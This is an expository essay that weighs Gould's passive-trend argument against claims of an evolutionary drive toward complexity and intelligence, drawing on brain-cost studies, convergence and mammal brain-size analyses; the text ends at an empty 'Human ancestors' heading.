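A trend can be "passive" and still involve natural selection, which may even create the lower limit on complexity. If losing any more parts would kill the simplest members of a group, selection keeps them from becoming simpler, and the group can spread only toward greater complexity.

A driven trend can occur without selection. Gregory gives the example of arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. If an early arthropod's limbs are all alike, almost any change to one makes them more varied. Complexity, meaning the number of different parts, then tends to rise whether or not it is useful.

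Random steps in complexity can't come from purely random changes in genes. A genome with 1,000 genes, each in one of two versions, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Desmond points out that lineages sampling these at random would explore almost none of them in the time available. Selection and other biases must guide the changes at a small scale. The coin flip in the model represents the combined effect of everything that acts on a lineage over a long period. A passive trend requires only that this effect raise complexity about as often as it lowers it.

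*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical note on Gould's book, objects that organisms can't become complex just by chance, because extra complexity takes energy and has to bring benefits that make up for it. That is true of each lineage, but it is compatible with a passive trend. A larger brain may be worth the energy for a crow, while a parasite does better by losing organs it no longer needs.

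The note also calls it absurd for Gould to suggest that most lineages may have a slight tendency to become simpler, since life had to become complex before it could simplify. The model shows that his suggestion is coherent. If 49 percent of steps go up and 51 percent go down, the average after 400 steps is still about 12, and the most complex lineage is near 60. The lower limit and time are enough to produce a rise despite a small downward bias.

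### Whether "no bias" is the right default

Gould's argument is attractive because it explains the rise with few assumptions, but Desmond thinks it is less simple than it looks. For a trait to be equally likely to change in either direction, environments that favour more of it must occur about as often over geological time as environments that favour less. Gould defended this assumption by saying that seas advance and retreat and climates warm and cool, so the sequence of local environments is effectively random.

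But a random sequence of environments won't necessarily favour increases and decreases equally often for every trait. Nearly every environment would select against butterfly-shaped wings the size of a horse, to use Desmond's example. For more realistic traits, such as body size, biologists have offered good arguments on both sides. Desmond concludes that assuming selection favours an increase with a probability of exactly one half is as speculative as assuming it usually does.

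Gould shows that life could have produced a few very complex species without any drive toward complexity, so their existence is weak evidence for one. This doesn't rule out a drive. Whether there was a drive toward intelligence depends on how often intelligence was an advantage, and we can't learn that from a model based on coin flips.

### Yudkowsky's charge of misrepresentation

The harshest criticism of *Full House* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He argues in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* that Gould attacked a belief in progress that no serious biologist had put forward since the 1960s. The biologist George Williams had argued against that belief in 1966 and won the argument. Yudkowsky accuses Gould of writing as if this had never happened, which he calls the moral equivalent of scientific fraud.

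Williams did make this point before Gould. Desmond quotes him as saying in 1966 that nothing in the basic structure of the theory of natural selection suggests cumulative progress. But the belief in progress had not died out. In 1992 the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that animals as a whole had "evolved upward" in brain and behavioural complexity, among other things, and *Full House* criticises Wilson's view directly. Wilson is also on a list of eminent biologists that Yudkowsky quotes as critics of Gould.

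Other writers also describe an unresolved dispute. *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins* (1999) describes biologists as deeply divided over progress for more than 150 years. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* cites the philosopher Michael Ruse, who argues that almost all evolutionary theorists have believed in progress. Gould himself says in his preface that others have made his central point before in other ways. He may well have given Williams too little credit, but "fraud" is far too strong. In any case, the charge concerns how Gould presented his argument and doesn't affect the results of the random walk.

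Yudkowsky also makes a scientific objection, which does affect the model. Copying errors constantly damage genetic information, and selection can remove only so many harmful mutations per generation before the population dies out. This limits how much useful information a genome can hold. A lineage far below the limit will tend to gain adaptations faster than it loses them, so the model is wrong to treat gains and losses as equally likely.

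Suppose the upward bias is 0.2 at zero, falls steadily to zero at 20 and turns negative above that. The lineages then gather around 20, with a standard deviation of about 7, and stay there. In Gould's model, by contrast, the spread has no upper bound. But this model supports the inherent-drive argument no better than Gould's does, because the rise stops.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the post, notes that "complexity" has many meanings, not all of which translate into an amount of genetic information. Yudkowsky thinks that vertebrate brains have improved in quality in some recent lineages. But despite his anger at Gould, he agrees with him that human intelligence doesn't illustrate a general trend. He regards it as a shift of emphasis that happened to succeed.

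### Arms races as a reply

The biologist Richard Dawkins reviewed *Full House* in *Human chauvinism* (1997). According to an outline of the review on the study site Knowt, he agrees that biologists should not measure progress by how closely animals resemble humans. He prefers to measure it by the features a lineage accumulates that suit it to its way of life. He thinks such features can build up when species evolve in response to each other, as in an arms race. Gazelles would have progressed in this sense if they run faster and turn more sharply than their ancestors did, regardless of any change in their brains.

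This is a good reply to Gould's broader claim that evolution contains no progress, but it doesn't undermine his statistical argument, which is about complexity. Gazelles can become better at escaping cheetahs for millions of years while the most common level of complexity among living things stays the same.

Wright complains that Gould's two books on complexity never mention arms races. But Gould had described one in an earlier article, in which crabs evolved stronger claws as snails evolved stronger shells, and he accepted that such trends can be predictable locally. He and Wright disagree about how far these trends extend.

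If species in general are adapting to ever more complex neighbours, as Wright argues, a passive trend can turn into a driven one, which does challenge the statistical argument. In the model, each lineage could have an upward bias equal to a hundredth of the current average. The bias would be negligible at the start and 0.08 once the average reached 8. As it kept growing, the whole distribution would eventually move away from the limit.

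Bacteria show that Wright's feedback can't act on all lineages. *Escherichia coli* lives in the human gut, inside one of the most complex organisms there is, and remains a single cell. Gould notes that one person's gut contains more of these bacteria than all the humans who have ever lived. The feedback might still act on most animals with brains, and measurements of brains can test that narrower claim.

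Wright also points to human ancestors, whose brains grew for about three million years with few pauses and no sign of reversal. He thinks explaining this as a series of lucky coin flips is about as plausible as saying God created all species in a few days. Part of the answer is that we are looking back at the lineage that rose furthest. In the unbiased model, where each step is equally likely to go up or down, the leading lineage after 400 steps has typically taken about 234 steps up and 166 down, so its history looks as if something favoured increase.

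That doesn't explain a record with no reversals, and Wright is probably right that selection favoured larger brains in our ancestors. But a passive trend across life as a whole is compatible with strong selection in a single lineage. The growth of human brains is evidence against pure luck in human evolution, but only weak evidence about whether other lineages were under the same pressure.

His best point is that a lottery can be certain to have a winner even though any particular ticket is very unlikely to win. Gould believed that a species as intelligent as humans would be extremely unlikely to appear if evolution started again, but his random walk doesn't support this. Chance determines which of the 1,000 lineages leads after 400 steps, but the leader is nearly always between 55 and 85. Whether human intelligence was likely depends on where it falls on such a scale. Some lineage was almost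 bound to reach 60, but probably none would have reached 200.

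## The case that high intelligence is costly and depended on chance

In Gould's random walk, a step up in complexity is no harder than a step down. But intelligence is probably harder to gain than to lose, because brains use a lot of energy. Some biologists think high intelligence is an advantage only under particular conditions, and that its appearance in humans depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is much harder to test because only one species has ever built a technological civilisation.

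### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's resting energy. An animal with a bigger brain has to find more food or save energy elsewhere. According to the expensive-tissue hypothesis, our ancestors did both by switching to a richer diet, which allowed them to have a smaller gut. An animal that lives on grass can't easily do the same.

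Large brains also take a long time to grow. Mammals with large brains for their body size tend to have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

Experiments on guppies have measured both a drawback and a benefit of larger brains. When researchers bred guppies for large or small brains, the large-brained lines had 19 percent fewer offspring. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* compared such fish in streams with predators. Large-brained females survived 13.5 percent longer than small-brained ones, while brain size made no difference to males. If offspring increase in proportion to survival time, a large-brained female would have 0.81 × 1.135, or about 0.92, times as many offspring over her life as a small-brained one. This estimate is very rough, but it shows how a real survival benefit can be too small to make up for having fewer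 offspring. With more dangerous predators, large-brained females might have more offspring than small-brained ones.

The benefit of a large brain also depends on conditions in wild birds. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey*, a study of 486 small birds in Finland, found that birds with larger heads were better at avoiding pygmy owls, but only when the risk was high. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that large-brained birds are unusually common in cold, unpredictable places, where flexible behaviour ought to be useful. Yet grouse have small brains and live in such places all year. In winter, spruce grouse eat conifer needles, which are plentiful and easy to find.

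### Longer lives, slower reproduction

The cognitive buffer hypothesis says that a large brain's benefits outweigh its disadvantages because it helps an animal cope with danger and food shortages. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested this on 303 populations of 224 bird species in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*. They compared each species' relative brain size with the share of adults that died each year. After allowing for similarities between related species and between birds from the same region, they found that species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates. They estimated brain size from close relatives for 40 species, but leaving these out didn't change the conclusion.

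Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that certain cockatoos weigh about as much as a willow ptarmigan or a spruce grouse but have brains three to four times as heavy. Between 6 and 12 percent of the cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35 percent of the ptarmigans and 50 percent of the spruce grouse. An adult lives about ten more years on average if its yearly risk of death stays at 10 percent, and about two more if it stays at 50 percent. These cases are more extreme than the typical effect, and cockatoos differ from grouse in many other ways. But *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found the same general pattern across 384 species, with larger-brained birds living longer.

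Large brains look much less helpful in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, a study of 474 species by Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016). They measured extinction risk by the Red List, an official ranking that runs from "least concern" to "critically endangered". They then used path analysis to separate the direct effect of brain size from its indirect effects. For example, a larger brain might lengthen pregnancy, which might slow a species' recovery from losses. They compared 36 possible networks of such links, allowing for body mass and shared ancestry.

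The study found no direct effect of brain size on risk across mammals as a whole. The danger came from slow reproduction. On the model's underlying risk scale, each unit of increase in the logarithm of pregnancy length raised risk by 0.49, with a 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 1.05. For weaning age, the figure was 0.51, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.81. The scale has no everyday meaning, so these numbers are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical size. The direct estimate for brain mass was 0.41, but its interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, which includes zero. In primates, however, larger brains were associated with higher risk both directly and indirectly.

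The bird and mammal results are compatible because a species can have a low death rate and still be in danger of extinction. Suppose that 10 percent of adults in a large-brained species die each year, and the species can replace at most 15 percent. In a small-brained species, 50 percent die, but the species can replace up to 80 percent. If hunters kill an extra 10 percent of the adults of each species every year, the small-brained species loses 60 percent and can still grow. The large-brained species loses 20 percent and replaces only 15 percent, so its numbers halve in about 14 years, even though its adults are twice as likely to survive each year.

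The mammal data partly fit this explanation. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with longer pregnancies and later weaning were at greater risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no clear relationship among the 40 species threatened mainly by habitat loss, though the sample is small. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that larger-brained parrots live longer, but that longer-lived species are also more likely to be threatened. *Slowly but Surely* reports that larger brains in primates also improve the survival of the young, although larger-brained species still have a lower maximum rate of population growth.

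Large brains may also have fewer drawbacks for many birds. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues point out that in species with helpless chicks, a larger brain doesn't seem to reduce the number of offspring, because the mother has help raising them. Large brains apparently don't increase extinction risk in birds.

Large brains seem to have protected mammals in the past too. University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of 224 carnivore species, which covered extinctions from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Species with relatively larger brains were much less likely to die out, except among the largest tenth by body size. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compares 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out after the start of the last ice age, about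 115,000 years ago. The survivors' brains were 53 percent larger for their body size when the comparison allowed for differences between orders, and 14 percent larger when it corrected more fully for ancestry.

This complicates the explanation based on hunting, because human hunters probably helped to cause those extinctions. Perhaps a clever animal can learn to avoid people with spears but has little chance against guns. The mammals least able to cope with humans may also have died out long before the Red List existed, leaving slow reproduction as the main weakness among the survivors. A large brain can make extinction more or less likely depending on the threat, so we shouldn't expect evolution to favour it everywhere.

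### Can a species be too intelligent to last?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence, the ability to solve many different kinds of problems, is a good survival strategy. He measures success mainly by how long a lineage lasts. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years and horseshoe crabs for about 450 million, both without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted 1,500 times as long.

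These examples show that a lineage can do very well without intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence is harmful, because Klotz compares whole groups of species with a single species, and mammals as a group have also lasted a very long time. Klotz admits that his examples are all survivors. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they are extinct. Persistence is only one measure of success. Insects have far more species than horseshoe crabs, and humans have spread across more environments than almost any other large animal.

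We can learn very little from a single young species about how long intelligent species usually last. Suppose they last one million years on average, with a constant risk of extinction. The chance that one survives for 300,000 years, as humans have, is then *e*^−0.3, or about 74 percent. If they last 100 million years on average, the chance is about 99.7 percent. Surviving this long is likely in either case, so our survival barely helps us choose between the two averages.

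Klotz also uses mass extinctions as tests. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 percent of species. Small bodies, broad diets and a burrowing or aquatic way of life helped animals survive. In mass extinctions generally, groups with a wide geographic range did better. Palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that mattered. Mammals' brains grew mostly after the impact, as mammals spread into niches the dinosaurs had left.

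But this is a poor test of high intelligence, because hardly any animals at the time had it. Mussini estimates that even the troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest relative brains, were roughly on a par with ostriches and chickens. Researchers don't list intelligence as a survival factor, but that is weaker evidence than a study that looked for an effect and found none. Studies by Abelson and by Dembitzer and colleagues did look for an effect and found that larger brains helped, though they cover more ordinary extinctions and the losses of the last ice age rather than a catastrophe on the scale of the asteroid.

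Klotz's most original claim, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Humans went about 290,000 years without farming, then developed nuclear weapons within another 10,000. Engineered pandemics may be another danger of our own making. Klotz argues that such dangers follow from intelligence itself, because the ability to understand and control the world brings the ability to wreck it. He thinks even artificial general intelligence with good aims would inherit the problem.

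Intelligence does create dangers, but other organisms can also undermine the conditions they live in. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere, and some geologists think this set off a worldwide glaciation. Intelligence can also remove risks that less intelligent species can do nothing about. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Klotz accepts that intelligence might prevent extinctions, but he thinks it creates risks faster than it learns to control them. That may be true of humans over the past century, but the only case we know of is weak evidence for a law about intelligent species, or about machines.

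Even if Klotz is right that intelligence is self-destructive, evolution might still produce intelligent species regularly. Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave more descendants, including traits that later endanger the species. His long-lived lineages are stronger evidence against an inherent drive toward intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have had 450 million years to evolve high intelligence and have not, which is hard to explain if evolution pushes every lineage toward it.

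### Replaying the history of life

Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Gould illustrated it in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* by imagining that we could rewind the history of life to some point in the distant past and let it run again. He thought that small early differences would send life down a different path each time, and that almost no replay would produce anything like humans.

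He started with the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal body plans appeared. If a few different groups had survived, there might have been no vertebrates. The NESS's *Is Intelligence Inevitable?* (2011) similarly points out that only one of more than 30 basic body plans led to vertebrates, and that technological intelligence then arose on just one tiny branch of them. The asteroid is a later example of chance, since large dinosaurs might have kept mammals small for much longer if it had missed.

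Experiments with bacteria can test, on a small scale, how repeatable evolution is. Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *E. coli*, all started from the same strain, in separate flasks. All 12 became better at growing in the flasks, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When the team restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability reappeared more often from later samples than from early ones, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely. The question is whether human intelligence more closely resembles faster growth, which was highly repeatable, or citrate feeding, which depended on the population's history.

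Mussini thinks Gould's argument overlooks how consistently life has recovered. Each mass extinction killed a different set of species, but diversity later resumed its growth, and more species meant more chances for one to become highly intelligent. This is a fair reply to the idea that high intelligence depended on one asteroid. A different asteroid might only have delayed it or led it to evolve in another group. The reply is less convincing for the Cambrian, because we don't know whether a world without vertebrates would have produced large brains.

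### Lineweaver and the Planet of the Apes

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues in more detail against any general tendency toward human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build radio telescopes. In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) describes the belief that there is an "intelligence niche" which other species will fill if humans leave it empty. He names this belief after the film *Planet of the Apes*, in which other apes learn to speak, farm and shoot after a nuclear war devastates human civilisation. He asks who occupied this niche one or two billion years ago, if it exists.

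He argues that people see a trend toward intelligence because they start with the trait in which humans are extreme. In the same way, an elephant that traced its ancestors back through time would find their noses getting shorter and might conclude that evolution favours long noses, even though most other animals' noses have stayed about the same length. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) also compares human intelligence with the elephant's trunk, saying that each evolved only once.

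Lineweaver also reports a debate between the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr. Sagan argued that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. He accepted that any one route to intelligence might be unlikely, but thought there might be so many routes that the total chance was substantial. Mayr replied that if being smart were simply better, plants, fungi and bacteria should have become smart as well. Sagan answered that microbes did, since some of them were our ancestors. Lineweaver notes that this misses Mayr's point, because the microbes that didn't give rise to animals have evolved for billions of years without becoming intelligent.

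Sagan's phrase "other things being equal" also leaves out most of the difficulty, because brain tissue uses so much energy that other things are rarely equal. His argument that there are multiple routes to high intelligence is much better and resembles Wright's comparison with a lottery. To judge the chance that high intelligence evolves by any route, we need to know how often other lineages have evolved at least partway toward it.

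### The reply from convergence

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Its best-known proponent is the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose 2003 book *Life's Solution* argues that the same solutions keep evolving because relatively few work well. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Sabre-toothed predators evolved among both placental mammals and relatives of the marsupials. The extinct thylacine, a marsupial, looked much like a wolf. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Conway Morris concluded that creatures functionally similar to humans were inevitable on other planets as well as on Earth.

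Convergence is a strong answer to Gould because separate lineages act as partial replays of evolution. If lineages with different starting points and different histories of accidents still evolve similar abilities, those abilities can't depend on one lucky sequence of events. Several groups of animals have evolved complex learning independently. In the table, the date for elephants comes from Mussini and the others come from Lineweaver.

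| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of complex behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | About 600 million years ago | Solve puzzles; carry objects to use later as shelters |
| Crows and parrots | About 310 million years ago | Make tools; solve problems in several steps |
| Dolphins | About 85 million years ago | Learn tool use from each other; form complex alliances |
| Elephants | Late Cretaceous, 100 to 66 million years ago | Use unfamiliar tools; remember and learn within large societies |

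New Caledonian crows make hooked probes from twigs and leaves to extract food. The designs differ from place to place in ways that suggest some birds have improved on older versions. Goffin's cockatoos make several different tools and use them in sequence, and keas in New Zealand have used sticks to set off baited traps. These birds use tools with their beaks, so fairly complex tool use doesn't require primate-like hands.

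Elephants evolved large brains independently of humans. Their early relatives had small brains for their size, and sustained growth in relative brain size began only about 30 million years ago, long after the elephant and human lineages had split.

Lineweaver objects that such cases are less independent than they look. He estimates that animals that evolved eyes separately had shared about 88 percent of their history beforehand. On the same basis, humans and dolphins have been separate for only about 2 percent of the history of life, and humans and octopuses for about 15 percent. These animals all inherited the same basic genetic machinery, which makes some changes much easier than others. If that machinery explains why brains grew more than once on Earth, we can't expect the same on a planet where life lacks it.

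This is a serious problem for predictions about aliens, but a smaller one for predictions about animals on Earth. The percentages also exaggerate it somewhat, because no animals existed for most of the shared period. Octopuses are the best evidence against Lineweaver here. Mussini writes that their last common ancestor with vertebrates plausibly had no brain, which would mean that octopuses and humans evolved theirs separately. The causes may also differ. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* links brain size in octopuses and their relatives to their surroundings rather than their social lives. But octopuses and humans both inherited the genes and cells of early animals. Convergence shows that complex learning can evolve repeatedly once animals exist, but it is little help in estimating how likely animals were to appear.

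### The missing second technological species

None of these animals has built a technological civilisation. Conway Morris himself has since become more doubtful about animal minds. Smithsonian Magazine describes a talk in which he argued that animals such as crows and chimpanzees fall far short of human reasoning and would never reach it. If so, convergence on tool use and problem-solving may not lead to human-like intelligence.

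Other animals seem to lack the kind of culture humans have, which accumulates without an obvious limit. Mussini argues that such culture requires a combination of general intelligence, social life, tool use and social learning. Many animals have some of these but may face other obstacles. Dolphins learn well from each other but have no hands and can't make fire underwater. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so each has to learn almost everything for itself.

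Lineweaver points out that neither octopuses nor dolphins have built a radio telescope, although octopuses split from our ancestors 600 million years ago and dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years. Mussini replies that octopus intelligence is much younger than the split, since it probably developed after their ancestors lost their shells. Octopuses are therefore little evidence of a very long failure. Dolphins are stronger evidence, because they have had large brains for roughly twice as long as our ancestors took to get from the split with chimpanzees to modern humans (less than 10 million years), and they still lack cumulative culture like ours.

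Mussini takes the speed of human evolution as a sign that the last stage isn't especially hard, but a step that happens quickly can still happen rarely. He also notes that Neanderthals, who separated from our ancestors more than 430,000 years ago, used fire, made ornaments and assembled tools from several parts. However, Neanderthals inherited large brains and toolmaking from the same ancestors as we did, so they hardly count as an independent case.

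Five other groups of intelligent animals give a rough idea of the odds. Octopuses, crows, parrots, dolphins and elephants all evolved complex learning without going on to develop advanced technology. We should leave humans out of the count because only a species that had succeeded could make it. If each group had a 45 percent chance of developing such technology by now, all five would fail only about 5 percent of the time. That figure rises to about a third if each had a 20 percent chance, and to about 95 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. The five failures are therefore good evidence that intelligent animals don't usually develop advanced technology, but five cases are too few to distinguish a chance of one in five from one in a hundred.

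## What brain-size evidence shows about the trend

Measurements of mammals show that brains have grown in only a few groups. If evolution pushed most lineages towards the intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, brains should have grown in ordinary lineages too, even though only humans have got that far.

### Telling a driven trend from a passive one

Gregory describes three tests for separating driven trends from passive ones. Biologists often use them together because none is conclusive alone.

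The simplest test is the test of the minimum. The minimum brain size usually rises in a driven trend but not in a passive one. But it can also rise because the smallest-brained groups die out and larger-brained ones replace them, even if brains never grow within any lineage.

The extinctions of the last ice age show this on a small scale, because smaller-brained mammals were more likely to die out. Removing the 50 extinct species from the 341 that Dembitzer and colleagues studied raises the average relative brain size by roughly 2 to 7 percent, depending on how the comparison corrects for shared ancestry, even though no surviving species has changed. The test can also miss a real drive if it acts on only part of a group, because the rest can stay near the limit and keep the minimum low.

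The most powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many descendants have a higher value. It works only if the ancestor was well above the lower limit. The table shows why. It uses the random-walk model of Gould's argument and gives the approximate positions of 100 descendants, relative to their ancestor, after 100 steps.

| Ancestor's level | Upward bias per step | Higher | Same | Lower |
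|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the limit) | None | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 (at the limit) | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | None | 46 | 8 | 46 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 97 | 1 | 2 |

Nearly all descendants of an ancestor at the lower limit are higher than it, with or without a bias. If the ancestor starts at 40, a bias makes an obvious difference, but a weak one is still easy to miss in a small sample. With a bias of 0.04 and only 20 descendants, about 12 would be higher than the ancestor and 6 lower. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to increase about 12 percent of the time.

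In practice, palaeontologists can rarely identify a true ancestor in the fossil record, so they compare earlier and later members of the same group or calculate what the ancestors were probably like from an evolutionary tree. Gregory warns that calculations using the tree without fossils are especially inaccurate when there is a trend, which is when biologists most need them.

The subclade test doesn't require data on ancestors. It applies when most species in a large group have low values and a few have very high ones, which gives the distribution a long upper tail. A lower limit alone can produce this shape, so biologists look at smaller groups within the large one that lie far from the limit. If the distributions of these smaller groups have the same long upper tail, something other than the limit is probably producing it. If they are roughly symmetrical, the trend looks passive.

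This test completely misses some drives, such as a constant upward bias like the one in the table, which moves a distribution upward without giving it a long tail. It can also indicate a drive where none exists if a smaller group has its own lower limit.

### Brain size in 1,504 mammals

Venditti and colleagues looked for a trend using the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species. They first estimated the brain mass expected for a given body mass, using the equation log *E* = *a* + *b* log *M* + *c*(log *M*)², where *E* is expected brain mass and *M* is body mass. The traditional straight line leaves out the last term. They estimated *c* at −0.019, which means the slope falls by about 0.04 with every tenfold increase in body mass. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order.

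They then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammals' evolutionary tree, and multiplied each branch's length in time by its rate. A branch of 10 million years with change at three times the background rate would count as 30. A living species' "pathwise rate" is the sum of these values along the branches from the root of the tree to that species. It measures how much its ancestors' relative brain size changed, in either direction. If most of the change was upward, species with high pathwise rates would have larger brains, on average, than species with low ones, whereas there would be no such difference if increases and decreases were equally common.

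Across mammals as a whole, species with more past change in brain size tend to have larger brains. But when Venditti and colleagues allowed the relationship to differ between groups, they found it in only three of the ten groups they tested. The slopes in the table relate logarithms, so the last column converts them into the effect of doubling the amount of past change.

| Group | Species | Slope | Relative brain mass after doubling |
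|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | 227 | 2.07 | 4.2 times as large |
| Carnivores | 197 | 1.85 | 3.6 times as large |
| Rodents | 349 | 1.00 | 2.0 times as large |
| Seven other groups | 663 | No clear trend | – |

Some of the other groups were small. A weak trend would be easy to miss in only 45 species of whales and dolphins, for example. But the sample included 298 bat species, more than the number of primate species, and bats showed no trend either.

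The slopes show how consistently brain size increased, but not how strongly natural selection favoured large brains. In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, Mix (2022) warns against treating a trend as a measure of selection, because a trend combines the effects of selection, extinction and changes in the environment.

Venditti and colleagues also estimated ancestral brain sizes and found that brain mass had increased on more than 80 percent of primate branches, while body mass had increased on fewer than 65 percent. They calculated the ancestral brain sizes with a model that already included the trends they had found. The percentages therefore help illustrate the model's results but are not independent evidence for them, even though they resemble the results of a very large ancestor–descendant test.

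Relative brain size changed at widely varying rates. On the branch that led to humans, it changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. In bats, it changed quickly at their origin and then at about two fifths of the background rate. According to the University of Reading's press release about the study, *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend* (2024), the early change in bats was a reduction. The demands of flight may have kept their brains small ever since.

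The press release also mistakenly states that humans evolved more than 20 times faster than "all other mammal species". That figure compares humans with the background rate, and the branch leading to Temminck's mouse evolved nearly as fast as the human one, at about 21 times the background rate. Fast change doesn't have to produce a large brain. The bowhead whale is on a branch that evolved at about nine times the background rate, and its family has some of the smallest brains relative to body size of any mammals.

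### How strong is the rodent trend?

The researchers' accounts differ on rodents. The paper reports a statistically significant trend in all three orders, but only primates and carnivores stand out in its comparison of how often brains and bodies grew. In a post about the paper, Venditti and colleagues say the trend is clear only in carnivores and primates, with rodents "showing some sign of a weaker trend". The press release lists all three orders without this caveat.

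Together the three orders contain 773 of the 1,504 species, or 51 percent, so a defender of the inherent-drive argument could fairly object that "only three orders" makes the trend sound rarer than it is. But that majority depends on rodents, which are the largest order of mammals and have the weakest evidence of the three. Without rodents, the figure drops to 28 percent.

### When the body changes more than the brain

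Changes in body size, like the shrinking of the Sicilian dwarf elephant, can also raise relative brain size. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, studied 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. They fitted straight lines relating brain mass to body mass, but let the line change at different points in the evolutionary tree. They found 30 groups of species with different brain-body relationships, and many of the shifts from one relationship to another came mainly from changes in body size.

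In their reconstruction, the early toothed whales had smaller brains than their ancestors, but their bodies had shrunk even more. With the slope of 0.54 that Smaers and colleagues estimated for a group including the whales' hoofed relatives, halving an animal's body mass would lower its expected brain mass by almost a third. If its actual brain mass fell by only 10 percent, its relative brain size would rise by almost a third.

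The reverse happened in seals and sea lions. As they moved into the water, their body sizes came to vary widely while their brain sizes varied much less, so large species ended up with small relative brains. Smaers and colleagues compare the California sea lion with the polar bear, which weighs about the same but has a brain twice as large. The sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition, relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. Ranking the two by relative brain size could easily misidentify the more intelligent animal.

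The animals with the largest brains evolved them in different ways. Elephants became much bigger, and their brains grew even faster than their bodies. In dolphins, the brain grew while the body shrank. Among human ancestors, brain size came to vary much more between species, while body size changed much less. If a single drive toward intelligence produced all these brains, it did so through very different changes in brain and body size.

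Venditti and colleagues disagree with part of this. They think increases in relative brain size came mainly from changes in the brain, and that many apparent differences between groups arise from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. The curve does explain some of Smaers and colleagues' results, such as the unusually shallow slopes they found in seals, bears and great apes, because it predicts shallow slopes for large animals.

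Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) later found a similar curve across a much wider range of animals in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, which covers 4,679 species, from insects to whales. When they divided most of these species into 51 smaller groups, only five groups departed clearly from the shared curve.

But the curve can't explain human ancestors, who had large bodies and the steepest slope, at 1.10. That estimate rests on only 11 data points and has a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 1.46, though even the lower bound is well above the 0.23 for great apes. Both teams agree that the brain itself grew in the human lineage. They disagree about how often it grew in other lineages, and a study that combined the curve with a large fossil sample would be a better way to settle that.

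### Whales

A change of method can easily produce a false trend, as research on whales shows. Earlier researchers had found a sudden jump in relative brain size when toothed whales appeared, around 34 million years ago. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, noticed that these researchers had generally estimated the body mass of older whales from their vertebrae or body length, and of later ones from the width of the joint between the skull and the neck. The method changed at almost the same point in the fossil record as the apparent jump.

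An animal's encephalization quotient depends heavily on the estimate of its body mass. For *Dorudon atrox*, an extinct whale, published estimates range from about 1,000 to 2,240 kilograms. With the commonly used exponent of 0.75, replacing Waugh and Thewissen's estimate of 1,023 kilograms with the highest one would lower the whale's quotient by about 44 percent.

Brain mass is uncertain too, because a whale's brain doesn't fill its skull. In two bowhead whales, blood vessels, membranes and fluid took up about two thirds of the cranial cavity, so treating the whole cavity as brain would have overestimated the brain's size about threefold.

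Waugh and Thewissen used the skull joint to estimate body mass before and after the supposed jump, and corrected the brain estimates with measurements from living mammals. They found that relative brain size rose about five million years earlier, with basilosaurids, a group of fully aquatic whales, and did not increase significantly when toothed whales appeared. This casts doubt on the shift that Smaers and colleagues placed at that point, which they had described as uncertain. However, Waugh and Thewissen had only seven specimens from the earlier period, so they could have missed a modest increase.

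Dolphins and their close relatives later evolved some of the largest relative brains of any animals. Over the same period, some baleen whales evolved relative brains among the smallest of any mammals, probably because their bodies became so huge. This spread in both directions fits Venditti and colleagues' finding of no overall trend in whales.

### Human ancestors

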